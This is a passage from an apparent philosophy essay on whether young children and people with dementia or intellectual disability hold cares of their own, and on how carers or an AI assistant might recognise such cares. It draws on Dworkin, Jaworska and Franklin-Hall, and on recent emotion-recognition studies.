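Hearing it means finding out what she wants and why. Her parents might discover that she thinks the vet will drive Bruno away in a van and that he will be frightened without her. Much of her refusal would then rest on a mistake they can correct. Ben can't explain himself, but his parents can notice the blanket and leave it where it is.

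If Maya's parents give her care weight, rather than only listening to her, they need a good enough reason to go against it, and it may change what they do. Suppose a neighbour has offered to take her out for the day so that she won't be upset. That would be easier for everyone, but Maya would hate to come home and find Bruno gone. If she can sit with him calmly, her parents should probably let her stay, even though they will have an awful afternoon and she will miss a day of school. This is partly for her own good, since she might otherwise be miserable for weeks. But even if a day at the zoo would leave her slightly happier overall, her wish to be with Bruno at the end would still count for something, as Martha's wish to help with research did.

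Maya's care for Bruno doesn't settle whether he dies on Friday, because he is in pain and what she is demanding would be bad for him. This explains the case better than the claim that a five-year-old can't have the final word about anything serious. Her care can be entirely her own while her opinion about how to act on it is wrong, and she doesn't know enough to see that it is. Her parents are also overriding her for the dog's good, not for her own as Mullin's first condition supposes, which makes this less of an intrusion into her life than it may look. An adult who loved Bruno and refused to let the vet near him would face the same objection on the dog's behalf.

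Maya can decide other matters, within reason, such as which blanket Bruno lies on, what she says to him, and where in the garden they bury him. Her parents have no better claim to decide these things, and she cares more. Schapiro, quoted on the academic blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, thinks adults mustn't hinder children's development as deliberators, and making these decisions would give Maya practice. But she should choose the place in the garden because Bruno was her dog, and it would be odd for her parents to tell her that the choice was hers because she needed the practice.

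They should also try to persuade her before Friday, and they can appeal to her care for Bruno. They can agree with her that it is terrible to lose him, show her that he can no longer stand up without crying, and ask what she thinks would be kind. If she still disagrees, they will have to go ahead anyway, and she may be furious with them for a long time. They could avoid her anger by telling her that Bruno had gone to live on a farm, but then she would spend the spring imagining him in a field, and her happiness about him would depend on something her parents knew to be false.

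## Do people with dementia or intellectual disability keep cares of their own?

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem to remember people's names. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while she was still well, had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In his example, she now needs such treatment and is plainly enjoying her life.

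Maya's parents could sometimes justify overriding her by appealing to the adult she would become. Dworkin makes a similar appeal to the adult Margo used to be, but her opinion is known because she put it in writing, whereas nobody knows what Maya will think at thirty.

### Dworkin on the authority of the earlier self

Dworkin thinks people have two kinds of interests. Their experiential interests are in having experiences they enjoy and avoiding ones they don't. Margo has an experiential interest in painting because she likes doing it. Their critical interests are in having what they value become a reality, whether or not they experience it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska illustrates critical interests with a sailor who wants his beautiful wooden boat to survive. Looking after the boat can serve his interest even after he dies.

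According to Dworkin, Margo still has experiential interests but can no longer think about how to make her life as a whole go better, so she has no current opinion about her critical interests. He thinks she still has those interests, though, and that the directive contains her last opinion about them. Because he thinks critical interests matter more than experiential ones, he concludes that following the directive is best for her, however much she enjoys her days.

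Dworkin also argues that following the directive respects Margo's autonomy, an argument Carter (2022) sets out in *Advance Directives*. Dworkin thinks we respect people's choices in order to protect their capacity to live by a distinctive sense of their own character. He rejects the explanation that we do so because each person usually knows what is good for her, since people without dementia also act against their own interests, as persistent smokers do. In his view, Margo has lost this capacity, and she last used it on this question when she signed the directive.

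Dworkin also considers a Jehovah's Witness who begs for a blood transfusion while delirious. He thinks doctors should refuse if they are certain the man will deeply regret the transfusion when he recovers. Many people would agree, but Margo's case is different. She won't recover, so she will never regret it if doctors save her life.

### Dresser's reply

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that someone deciding for a patient can affect only the patient's present and future. It may be unfortunate that Margo's earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but nobody can change the past. Dworkin can reply that if we can still look after the sailor's boat for his sake, we can still act for the sake of the woman who signed the directive.

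Two of Dresser's other objections are harder to answer. She points out that many people take life one day at a time, and that their projects and pleasures are hard to tell apart. When Rosa cooks for her brother, she is doing something she values and also having a nice evening. Even in perfect health, someone like Rosa may have no settled view of how her life should go. Dresser also points out that when Margo signed her directive, she didn't know what dementia would be like or what treatments would exist by the time she had it. She may have pictured herself as frightened and humiliated, and if so, she was wrong about the life she was refusing.

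Dresser also thinks that a patient's interests depend on her present physical and mental capacities. She calls it nonsense to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many severely impaired patients. On this view, Margo would be free of her directive, but patients like her seem to have little left except comfort and pleasure. The choice would then be between following the considered conviction in her directive and letting her enjoy some pleasant afternoons, and it isn't obvious that her enjoyment should take priority. Jaworska replies to Dworkin that many people with dementia have more left than comfort and pleasure.

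### Mrs Rogoff's cooking

In her 1999 article, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer generate critical interests. One of her examples is Mrs Rogoff, who had Alzheimer's disease and still cared about her cooking. Packard uses the case to explain Jaworska's idea that caring helps a person uphold a conception of herself, so threatening what she cares about also threatens part of her identity.

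Suppose a woman like Mrs Rogoff can't follow a recipe any more, and a helper does most of the cooking. If she is ashamed when a guest leaves half his soup, and proud when he asks for more, then she still thinks of herself as a cook, and it matters to her that the food she serves is good. If she just liked soup, she wouldn't mind who had made it or whether the guests finished theirs.

Jaworska also discusses a patient who wanted to help by taking part in research. Hirsch based Martha on this patient, whom Steven Sabat first described in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The wish to help other people looks like a critical interest by Dworkin's own definition, because it isn't a wish for a pleasant experience, even if helping turns out to be pleasant. Yet the patient may be unable to assess her life as a whole.

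Carter summarizes three marks that Jaworska's article uses to distinguish values like these from mere desires. A person thinks her values are correct, her self-worth is tied to them, and she thinks it is important to realize them regardless of what she experiences. Martha would meet all three if she thought it would be a mistake to stop caring about other patients, felt ashamed when she was too tired to help them, and wanted the research to succeed even if she never heard the results. She could meet them without having any view about her life as a whole.

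Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, quotes another passage from the article, in which Jaworska says that people can typically give a rationale for what they value and that their values are open to criticism. Valuing in this sense requires a good deal of thought, much more than caring does on her 2007 account. As Franklin-Hall notes, that account doesn't require a person to judge that what she cares about is good, or to feel pride or shame about it.

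The change matters for people whose dementia is getting worse. Martha may lose the ability to explain why helping is good long before she stops caring whether she helps. It would then be doubtful by the 1999 standard whether any of her attitudes toward helping were still her own, but by the later standard her concern for other patients could be.

It is less clear what Jaworska's argument implies for Margo herself. Margo likes painting, but from what Firlik tells us, she may do no more than like it. If somebody spilled tea on her picture and she cheerfully started another, she probably just enjoyed using the brush. If she tried to rescue it because she had meant it for her daughter, she would seem to care about something.

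### Feelings that outlast memories

A care is a lasting pattern, so we might wonder whether someone who forgets what happened ten minutes ago can have any. The answer depends partly on whether emotions can outlast memories.

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied people with severe amnesia after damage on both sides of the brain to the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories. According to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*, the researchers showed them sad film scenes on one day and funny ones on another, and asked how they felt before the films, straight afterwards, and 20 to 30 minutes later. In memory tests five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the patients remembered few details, if any, but at the last rating they still felt sadder or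 happier than before the films. The group was small, and these patients didn't have dementia.

In *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) then ran a similar experiment with 17 patients who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of the same age, sex and education. According to Jørgensen's *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*, they watched two sets of eight film clips, each set lasting 18 minutes. One of the sad clips was the scene in *Sophie's Choice* where a mother must choose which of her children will live. Five minutes later, four of the patients couldn't recall a single factual detail, and one didn't remember seeing any films. Yet the patients' sadness lasted more than half an hour, even in those with no conscious memory of the clips. Jørgensen adds that the less patients remembered, the longer they tended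 to stay sad. In *Hooked on a Feeling*, Reschke-Hernández, Belfi and colleagues (2020) later studied people with Alzheimer's disease using familiar music instead of films, and found that the emotions lasted up to 20 minutes.

These results are good evidence that people with memory loss can have lasting emotions, but much weaker evidence of caring. A patient who is sad for half an hour, without knowing what she is sad about, seems to be in a mood. Discover's *The memory fades, the emotion remains* also compares her state to a mood, and to clinical depression. When someone cares, her emotions are *about* something and change with how it is doing, which the experiments didn't test for.

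*Emotional Memory in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* (Okada and Matsuo, 2012) describes two patients who lost a close relative during follow-up and remembered the death for a long time, although their disease got worse. This comes closer to showing that patients keep cares of their own, because the memory concerned a particular person. But there were only two patients, and someone can remember a death without still grieving.

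Even a very poor memory needn't rule out caring. Suppose Harold, who has moderate dementia, starts to worry at about four every afternoon that his wife Jean hasn't come home. He goes to the window and asks the carer whether the roads are bad. He is delighted when he hears Jean's voice in the kitchen, but a quarter of an hour later he is back at the window. This looks like Clare's fear about her gas cooker, except that hers returned although she remembered that the gas was off, whereas Harold's worry returns because he has forgotten that Jean is home. Given what he remembers, his worry starts and stops when it should. He couldn't say what he was worried about yesterday, but he was worried about Jean then too, and will be again tomorrow. If a care has to connect different times in a person's life, Harold's seems to do so without much help from memory.

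In *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia*, however, people with amnesia scored lower on some measures of empathy than healthy people did. Their relatives largely agreed with their self-ratings, and in several cases rated them slightly lower still, so the low scores probably weren't just due to the difficulty of describing how you usually treat people when you can't remember it. Less empathy doesn't have to mean less caring, since Harold can be frightened for Jean without sharing her feelings. But the study is a reason not to assume that memory loss leaves people's feelings for each other unchanged.

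Carter cites research suggesting that people who can't make their own medical decisions commonly keep a stable set of preferences. If Martha wanted to join the research on Monday, dreaded it on Tuesday and had no opinion on Wednesday, nobody could sensibly plan around her wishes. Stability makes her wishes easier to follow, but it doesn't make them cares, just as it wouldn't make Paul's wish for sweets a care.

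There is less evidence about the later stages of dementia. Of the 17 patients in the film study, ten had very mild dementia and seven had mild, so none had reached the moderate stage that much of the philosophical argument is about. For that stage, the case for lasting cares rests mostly on individual patients such as Mrs Rogoff. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias*, a review, claims that emotions survive into the late stages and that people's reports of their daily emotions remain reliable. Even if that is true, a woman in a late stage could reliably report being happy without caring about anything in particular. Someone who has visited her every week for a year probably has better evidence of what she cares about than the experiments provide.

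### When the disease changes someone's mind

Even if a patient cares about things now, it is a further question whether those cares should outweigh what she valued for fifty years. Jaworska gives authority to the interests of anyone who can still value things, so she thinks others can set aside such a patient's conflicting earlier interests. Franklin-Hall reads her later work as extending this authority to patients who can care but not value things, and he thinks this gives their present outlook too much power.

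One of Franklin-Hall's examples is Ms Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and has been giving away the family heirlooms. She takes joy in handing them to neighbours and friends, but she used to think it important to keep them in the family. Since she still cares about making people happy, Jaworska's view seems to imply that her old wish no longer counts. Franklin-Hall asks us to suppose that Ms Bell stops caring about the heirlooms at 85, and by 88 can't care about anything. Her earlier values would then apply again, so she would have an interest in keeping the heirlooms until 85, lose it for three years, and regain it at 88. As he says, this is strange. When Ms Bell was 85, her daughter could even predict that keeping them would later become good for her mother.

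Franklin-Hall prefers to consider each value separately. When a healthy person gives up a value, it makes sense to ask her why, because she can still understand what she used to see in it. He calls this being answerable for the change. If Ms Bell can no longer understand why the heirlooms mattered, she hasn't reconsidered them. He quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark about such a patient that "the disease changed her mind". So the value remains hers, as her last real judgment about the heirlooms, and she still has what he calls an enduring interest in keeping them in the family.

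Franklin-Hall applies this to Mr O'Connor, another patient Jaworska discusses. Mr O'Connor had been deeply religious and thought it completely unacceptable to take his own life or to withhold life-saving treatment. As Alzheimer's disease damaged his reasoning, most of his religious beliefs faded. He is now grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die. Unlike Margo's, his earlier self would insist on treatment. Franklin-Hall thinks Mr O'Connor's old faith should still have some weight if he can no longer understand it.

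Mr O'Connor's grief and Ms Bell's pleasure in giving may still be their own. Franklin-Hall says that present concerns can also be a source of critical interests. He imagines a scholar who can no longer care about his research but has come to appreciate simply being with his family. Acting in this man's interests might mean both finishing his projects for him and making sure he sees the people he loves. That seems better than choosing one of his perspectives and ignoring the other. Ms Bell's daughter could likewise quietly put away the two or three things her mother treasured most and leave her plenty to give away.

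Some philosophers would say that putting them away doesn't benefit Ms Bell. Franklin-Hall reports that Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, holds that something can't directly benefit a person at a time unless she responds positively to it then, or would if she knew about it. Franklin-Hall replies with a story about Jay, who abandoned his family and longs for his daughter to forgive him. She calls to tell him she forgives him, but he is so ill that the call only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Her forgiveness was plausibly still good for him. But Jay presumably still wanted it despite his fever and exhaustion, just as Joan still cared for Sam during a depression that would lift. Ms Bell's old attachment may be gone, so Jay's story doesn't show that her former values still affect how well her life is going.

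Franklin-Hall avoids life-and-death cases because he thinks high stakes can distort the argument. Jaworska discusses them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and suggests comparing how much is at stake for the earlier self and the present one. If Margo signed her directive to protect the integrity of her life story, a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that otherwise went well, while for Margo now, survival is at stake. Jaworska thinks the present interest should take priority even if the patient has lost the capacities that make someone a person. This is convincing for directives that people sign to protect their life story, but it would be harder to set aside a directive that a mother had signed so that her care wouldn't use up the money her disabled son lived on.

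### Would Margo disown her directive?

Carter tries to avoid setting autonomy against well-being by having whoever decides for Margo ask only what she would authentically prefer. Carter adapts Christman's test, so a preference is authentic if Margo wouldn't deeply repudiate it on reflection. Since she can't reflect, others must do so for her, using what they know of her settled dispositions. Carter thinks Margo would be very unlikely to repudiate her contentment and much more likely to feel alienated from the directive. Carter therefore concludes that the doctors should save her life if the treatment is harmless and her only reason for refusing it was to avoid living with dementia.

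Other directives would pass this test. Suppose a man with dementia once refused an operation because it would probably leave him doubly incontinent, which he regarded as an intolerable indignity. Carter says we shouldn't assume he has stopped minding about this just because he has dementia. But if he has since had a few accidents and they didn't bother him, he may have stopped minding. Or suppose Margo had refused resuscitation both because she didn't want to live with dementia any longer than necessary and because resuscitation was unlikely to work on a frail old woman and would hurt her. She seems to have lost the first reason, but nothing suggests that she now minds pain less, so the doctors should respect her refusal. Carter infers that people should discuss their reasons when they plan their care, which is good advice whichever theory is right.

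It is hard to decide which Margo we should imagine reflecting. Carter rejects the Margo who signed the directive, since she didn't know what living with dementia would be like, and chooses Margo as she is today with the ability to reflect added. But a woman who could reflect might start to worry again about how her life was ending. Carter grants that this is conceivable, but thinks it is irrelevant because the real Margo shows no sign of such a worry and will never be free of dementia. So although the proposal starts from a test of reflection, how Margo feels and behaves now decides the case. We don't need the imagined reflection when it agrees with the attitudes we can already see in her, and Carter tells us to ignore it when it doesn't.

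Franklin-Hall imagines the reflection differently. He would have us picture Margo just before she fell ill, watching her later self at the easel and sympathizing with her, and ask what she would want, knowing that she was about to take the painter's place. This Margo has the information that Carter says the earlier one lacked. She might tear up the directive, or she might be appalled to see her later self painting the same picture again.

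It seems more useful to find out what matters to the real Margo. Carter treats her happiness as evidence that she has a settled disposition to go on living, but someone can enjoy every afternoon without having any attitude towards living through more of them. If Margo looks forward to her daughter's visits and worries when her daughter is late, she has something to lose besides pleasure, and a present concern to weigh against the directive. If she is only content, Dworkin's argument is harder to resist. Even then, many doctors would find it very difficult to let a happy woman die of something they could easily treat, and they would have a reason to treat her that doesn't depend on whether she cares about anything.

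### The grandfather's truck

Most decisions for people with dementia are less dramatic, and the person can often take part in them. In supported decision-making, trusted people help someone make a decision instead of making it for her. One commentary on this approach warns that if supporters only have to follow a person's preferences, an unscrupulous supporter can talk her into preferences that benefit the supporter. The commentary argues that supporters should promote what the person *values* and protect her ability to value things. They might help her imagine how each option would turn out, or steer her from a goal she can't reach to one that serves the same value. They could also encourage her to choose a care home where the staff ask residents what they care about.

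The commentary takes an example from Jaworska's 1999 article. A grandfather with dementia badly wants a new truck. He also values his grandchildren's financial security, but he doesn't see that buying the truck would put it at risk. According to the commentary, his supporters should first try to persuade him, then override him if he won't change his mind and the purchase really would defeat what he values.

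This is hard to reconcile at first with Jaworska's argument that Lazaroff's choice might deserve the highest protection even though it went against his values. If a doctor may not cite Lazaroff's values to refuse him his operation, it isn't obvious why a family may cite a grandfather's values to refuse him his truck.

The cases may differ because Lazaroff's choice came from something he cared about. If the grandfather saw the truck in an advertisement and will forget it within days, his desire for it isn't a care, and overriding it doesn't override a care. But if he drove trucks for forty years and has been miserable since his last one was scrapped, he cares about having a truck as well as about his grandchildren, and his supporters need a better reason to favor one care over the other.

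The grandfather's supporters have grounds for overriding him because he doesn't see that buying the truck would use up his grandchildren's money. If he understood this, he could buy it anyway. His family might think him selfish, but they would have no right to stop him. In the example, he isn't choosing the truck over his grandchildren, because he doesn't realize that he has to choose. If his supporters can't get him to see the conflict, they may have to protect his grandchildren's security on his behalf. The commentary mentions that he doesn't see the conflict, but its reason for overriding him emphasizes that the purchase would undermine his values. It would be better to require both that the choice undermines the person's values and that the person can't see this. Supporters could then protect people from conflicts they can't see, without preventing them from knowingly acting against their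 values.

The people who are surest that the grandfather's money should go to his grandchildren may be the grandchildren's parents. They should have to show that he cares about the children's security now, not just that a good grandfather would. They should also look for a way to spare him the choice. If he mostly misses driving round the farm with a dog beside him, a nephew with a truck could take him out on Saturdays.

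### Lifelong intellectual disability

Someone who has had a severe intellectual disability since birth may never have been able to make complicated medical decisions. In that case, they have no earlier, competent self to consult, and the conflict Dworkin found in Margo's case doesn't arise.

The law usually treats such patients differently from people like Margo. It favours substituted judgment for people who used to be competent, which means working out what the patient would have chosen. If the patient was never competent, it uses a best-interests standard, based on what would be good for them. Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a surrogate who applies the best-interests standard properly will often start from what the patient values or cares about, and not only from general goods such as a long life and freedom from pain.

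Suppose Kevin, a man with a mild intellectual disability, needs a drug for epilepsy but can't compare the two his doctor suggests. The first controls seizures slightly better, but it would make his hands shake. Every Sunday, Kevin helps his sister bath her baby, and he talks about it for most of the week. A surrogate who considered only his seizures would choose the first drug, but one who knew how much he cares about bathing the baby would at least ask whether the second was good enough. Jaworska thinks relying on what a patient cares about fails only for patients who lack even the starting points of a decision, such as infants and people with very severe brain damage. For them, comfort and other general goods have to guide the choice.

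Kevin's attachments may also help him understand what he owes to other people. Shoemaker argues that people with mild intellectual disability can grasp moral reasons through those they love. Kevin might not follow an explanation of property rights, but he might see at once why he shouldn't take a bicycle he finds outside a shop if his sister asks him to imagine that it was hers. If he can understand this, his carers don't have to excuse everything he does. If he takes the bicycle anyway, his sister can be cross with him, and he can take it back and say sorry.

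## How could an observer or an AI recognize caring?

Kevin's sister can see that he cares about bathing her baby because she is there when he does it. A new support worker, or an AI assistant that talked to Kevin every day, would have to infer it from signs and consider what else could have produced them.

If caring about something makes a person emotionally vulnerable, she should be pleased when it does well, upset when it does badly, and distressed if she loses it. If caring connects different times in her life, as Jaworska thinks, her concern should keep coming back over weeks and lead her to make plans. Emotions also direct attention, so she should notice news about the thing without anyone pointing it out. And if she wants it for its own sake, she shouldn't be satisfied with an equally pleasant substitute.

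Each of these signs can also appear in someone who doesn't care:

| Sign | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Her emotions change as the same thing fares well or badly | Politeness: she matches the mood of whoever brings the news | Tell her the news in a neutral voice |
| Her concern recurs over weeks | Prompting: someone asks her about it every day | Stop asking and see whether she still mentions it |
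| She notices it without help | Anxiety: she looks for danger everywhere | See whether she notices good news about it too |
| She makes plans to protect it | Fear of blame: she thinks it is her job | See whether she would still mind if someone else were responsible |
| She is distressed when she loses it | Habit: the loss has upset her routine | See whether a new routine settles her |
| She refuses substitutes | Dislike of anything unfamiliar | Offer a substitute she already knows well |

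Politeness is especially easy to mistake for caring in people who have dementia. Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *DementiaBank-Emotion*, studied recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease describing a picture, and found that laughter often helped them save face when they were struggling to communicate. A woman who laughs warmly when her son mentions her old choir may be hiding that she can't remember it. If she also hums the alto part while she washes up, her son has better evidence that she cares about the choir.

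A person's refusal to accept a substitute is easy to misread, because what counts as a substitute depends on what the person cares about. Suppose a widower's family offers to replace his dying apple tree. If he would be happy with another apple tree, he probably cares about having apples or about growing things. If he wants to keep this particular tree, it may be because his wife planted it. An observer who saw him refuse a sapling would learn that he cared about something, but might still be wrong about what.

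People can also care without showing any of these signs. Joan's depression hid her concern for Sam for months, and some people don't talk about what matters to them. So seeing several signs is much stronger evidence that someone cares than seeing none is that she doesn't.

### The biscuits and the garden

In an invented example, Edith is 81, has moderate dementia, and lives at home with a voice assistant that her daughter set up. Over four weeks she asks the assistant for biscuits twenty times and mentions her garden six times. She worries about her camellia when frost is forecast, and when the camellia flowers she is delighted and tells the assistant to come and look.

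Edith asks the assistant for biscuits far more often than she raises any other topic, because she gets hungry, likes biscuits, and forgets that she has just had one. She is equally happy with a slice of cake, and once she has eaten it she loses interest until the next time. Twenty requests are therefore hardly better evidence that she cares about biscuits than five would be, since hunger and forgetting would produce either number.

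Her remarks about the garden are harder to explain in this way. Her feelings change with the camellia's condition, and she raises the subject herself and returns to it in each of the four weeks. Edith is fictional, so we can use made-up numbers to estimate how much this should change the assistant's opinion.

Suppose that, of the topics someone like Edith mentions now and then, one in five is something she cares about. The prior odds that she cares about the garden are then 1 to 4. The strength of each sign is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the sign is if she cares than if she doesn't. If 60% of people who cared about a garden would show her pattern of worry and joy, and 20% of people who didn't care would show it too, the ratio is 3. Suppose that raising the subject herself and returning to it every week each have a ratio of 2. If the signs are independent, we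 multiply:

(1/4) × 3 × 2 × 2 = 3

The odds are now 3 to 1 that she cares about the garden, which is a probability of 75%.

But the signs may not be independent. Perhaps Edith's chair faces the window, so she sees the garden every day and comments on it. This would explain both why she brings it up unprompted and why she does so often, and the assistant would be counting the same evidence twice. If we treat these two signs as one with a ratio of 2, the odds are (1/4) × 3 × 2 = 1.5, and the probability falls to 60%.

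The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one topic in ten were something she cared about, the same evidence would give about 57% with three independent signs and 40% with two. New evidence can count against her caring. Suppose her daughter tells her that frost has killed the camellia, and she shows no reaction. If that lack of reaction is three times as likely when she doesn't care as when she does, the original 75% falls to 50%.

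Nobody knows the real ratios, so an assistant that reported a 75% chance that Edith loved her garden would be claiming far too much precision. The calculation is more useful for showing which mistakes matter. A system that counts mentions will overestimate how much Edith cared about biscuits, and one that treats every remark about the garden as independent evidence will soon become almost certain that she loved it, on weak grounds.

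### How well can AI systems read emotions?

The calculation assumes that the assistant can tell when Edith is worried and when she is delighted. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give reasons to doubt that it can, even for people without dementia.

One difficulty is that much of what people feel isn't in what they write. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who said which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their posts expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their F1 scores rose when they found the emotions the author reported and fell when they added others, with 1 as a perfect score. The models averaged 0.40, compared with 0.32 for people of the author's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 for people who differed in at least two of these.

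Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified about half of the emotions that writers reported, but well under half of the emotions the models attributed to writers were ones the writers had reported. Newer models may do better, but no reader can find a feeling that left no trace in the text. The low human scores suggest that this is part of the problem, although choosing among 27 emotions is also harder than telling whether Edith is pleased or upset.

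Faces and bodily signals might give the assistant more evidence. In *MECO*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) showed 42 older adults in China (average age 74) videos chosen to make them feel happy, sad, angry, tense, bored or neutral. Fifteen had mild cognitive impairment, which is less severe than dementia. The researchers filmed the participants' faces, measured their brain and heart activity, and asked them afterwards what they had felt. They then trained fairly simple systems to sort the recordings into five kinds of emotion, a task in which random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

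The best result was about 66% when a system had already learned from recordings of the same person, but about 26%, only slightly better than guessing, when the person was new to it. With three broad classes of feeling, where guessing would give 33%, the systems reached about 42% on new people.

The higher figure probably overstates how well the systems work. They were trained on the first part of each recording and tested on the last part, so they may have learned how someone was sitting during a particular video. Head position alone was enough for about 53%. An assistant that had learned what Edith looked like on Monday would need to recognize her worry on Thursday in a different chair, and this experiment didn't test that.

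Even human listeners find it difficult to recognize emotion in the speech of people with dementia. Jeong and colleagues had clinicians and technical researchers label the emotion in 1,492 utterances by 108 speakers, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. They measured agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the patients' speech was 0.09 at first. After workshops on difficult cases, it rose to 0.31 on one batch and 0.23 on another.

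The raters couldn't agree on an emotion for 137 of the patients' 752 utterances, compared with 9 of the healthy speakers' 740. Some of this difference may come from the method, because five people rated each patient, while the researchers used three people's ratings for the healthy speakers. But the ambiguous utterances also tended to be shorter, quieter and flatter in tone. If trained listeners can't agree whether a woman sounds sad, we can't use their labels to show that an AI system has identified her emotion correctly.

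These errors would weaken the evidence about Edith. Suppose the assistant detects her pattern of worry and joy 70% of the time when it is there, but also reports it 30% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio for that sign then drops from 3 to about 1.4. With the other two signs unchanged, the probability that she cares about her garden falls from 75% to about 59%, and if those two are really one sign, it falls to about 42%. In that last case, the assistant would conclude that she probably doesn't care, even though her behavior hasn't changed.

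### Learning what matters to one person

A system that follows one person for long enough might make up for unreliable readings on any single day. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with an AI companion that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. A language model then used each person's conversations to predict how they would answer a questionnaire about 19 general values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for nature.

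On a six-point scale, the model's estimate of a value matched the person's own answer 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the profile based on their own answers to the model's. This is a respectable result for a month of casual conversation, but most of these people talked easily about their lives, and Edith may not.

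An AI could make a serious mistake about what someone cares about by treating silence as indifference. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading its fluent explanation, he began to think the model was right and that he didn't think about the subject much. A person with dementia may be even less able to object when an assistant tells her what she cares about.

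Another participant said she valued nature highly, but the model gave it a low score. She thought the discrepancy was fair because she cared about nature but wasn't doing much for it. The low score may reflect something about her conduct. But someone can care about a thing and do little to protect it, especially if she is tired or poor, or doesn't know what would help.

Other research follows people for much longer. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes the system that ranked first overall in a competition based on essays American service workers had written over several years. The writers had rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were at the time, and teams had to estimate these ratings and forecast later ones. Forecasting how someone will feel from her past comes closer to recognizing what she cares about than labelling one sentence does, but a forecast that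 a waiter will be miserable next week doesn't identify what he will be miserable about.

None of these studies tests whether a system can recognize caring itself, and none involves children. A study of emotions can show whether an AI system knows that Edith is worried, and a study of values can show whether it knows that she thinks nature is important. Neither shows whether it can recognize that her worry in January and her joy in March are about the same plant.

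A test of this would also need a way to find out what people really care about. Li and Yun and their colleagues could compare a system's answers with what people said about themselves. But people can be wrong about what they care about, as Nadia was about her home town, and a two-year-old or someone with advanced dementia may not be able to say what they care about at all.

It would be better to have the system predict Edith's reactions. After four weeks with her, it might predict that she will be upset if the gardener cuts back the camellia, but won't mind if the shop runs out of her usual biscuits as long as there is cake. Researchers could then see whether the system did better than her daughter, or than a program that only counted words. They would have to wait for such things to happen, because it would be cruel to tell Edith that her camellia had died just to test a prediction.

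### Differences in how people show their feelings

Global Workplace Law & Policy (2025) reports that critics of emotion recognition doubt its scientific basis and point out that emotions depend on context. Some of the findings above fit this criticism. Li's readers did better with authors who resembled them, and Chen's systems did little better than guessing with new people. A Korean participant in Yun's study thought Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, so even her questionnaire answers might have understated how strongly she felt.

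Comparing someone's behaviour with how she usually behaves should help an observer recognize caring. Jeong's experienced raters said they listened for changes from a speaker's typical pattern, whereas a new rater mostly relied on the written guidelines. Edith might say "not too bad" about almost everything, in which case "lovely" from her would mean more than a shout of joy from her neighbour. Her daughter could tell the assistant about this habit on the first day.

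Dementia can also change the usual pattern. Chen and her colleagues note that people with mild cognitive impairment often show little in their faces while their bodies still react strongly. If Edith's face became less expressive over the winter, an assistant that compared her with last summer might conclude that she had stopped caring about the garden. It would first need to check whether she had also become less expressive about her daughter, the news and her tea.

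### Attachments that an assistant helps to create

An assistant that talks to someone every day influences what it observes. If it asks Edith about her garden each morning, she will talk about it often. It may even revive an interest she had lost, and that interest could become entirely her own, like a love of cricket that began with a father's Saturday outings. But the assistant couldn't then cite her daily remarks as evidence that she had cared all along. It would at least need to record who raised the subject.

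People can also become attached to the assistant itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model internally so that some people got a warm version, which joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the relationship, while others got a cool, formal one.

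At first, people found the warm versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Over the month, people who had the warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and relied on the model somewhat more. Everyone's sadness at parting rose over the four weeks, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, while their sense that the model understood them declined. Kirk and her colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, and they found no clear benefit to people's mental or social health.

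Someone who is sad to lose the assistant and turns down a different one shows two of the listed signs of caring, distress at loss and refusal of a substitute. But she may be sad only because she will miss the conversations, and an observer using the list could easily mistake that for caring. To find out whether she cared about the assistant, we would have to ask whether she minded how it fared when she wasn't using it. Paul's parents faced a similar question about whether he cared how Fluffy was or only about having a hamster.

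The participants were a cross-section of British adults, so the effects on someone like Edith could be larger or smaller. She might forget each conversation and never become attached, or she might rely on a friendly voice more than a busy forty-year-old does. Either way, if a company built a warm assistant and then cited its users' distress as proof that they cared about the assistant, it would be relying on evidence it had helped to produce.

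### Privacy and the EU's rules

Anyone who knows what a person cares about can use that knowledge to hurt or persuade her. Yun and her colleagues warn about "weaponized empathy", in which a conversational agent uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them. A salesman who knew about Edith's camellia could sell her almost any frost cover. Learning what she cares about is also intrusive, since an assistant can't compare her moods over a month without keeping some record of them. She may not be able to give meaningful consent to this, or remember that she did.

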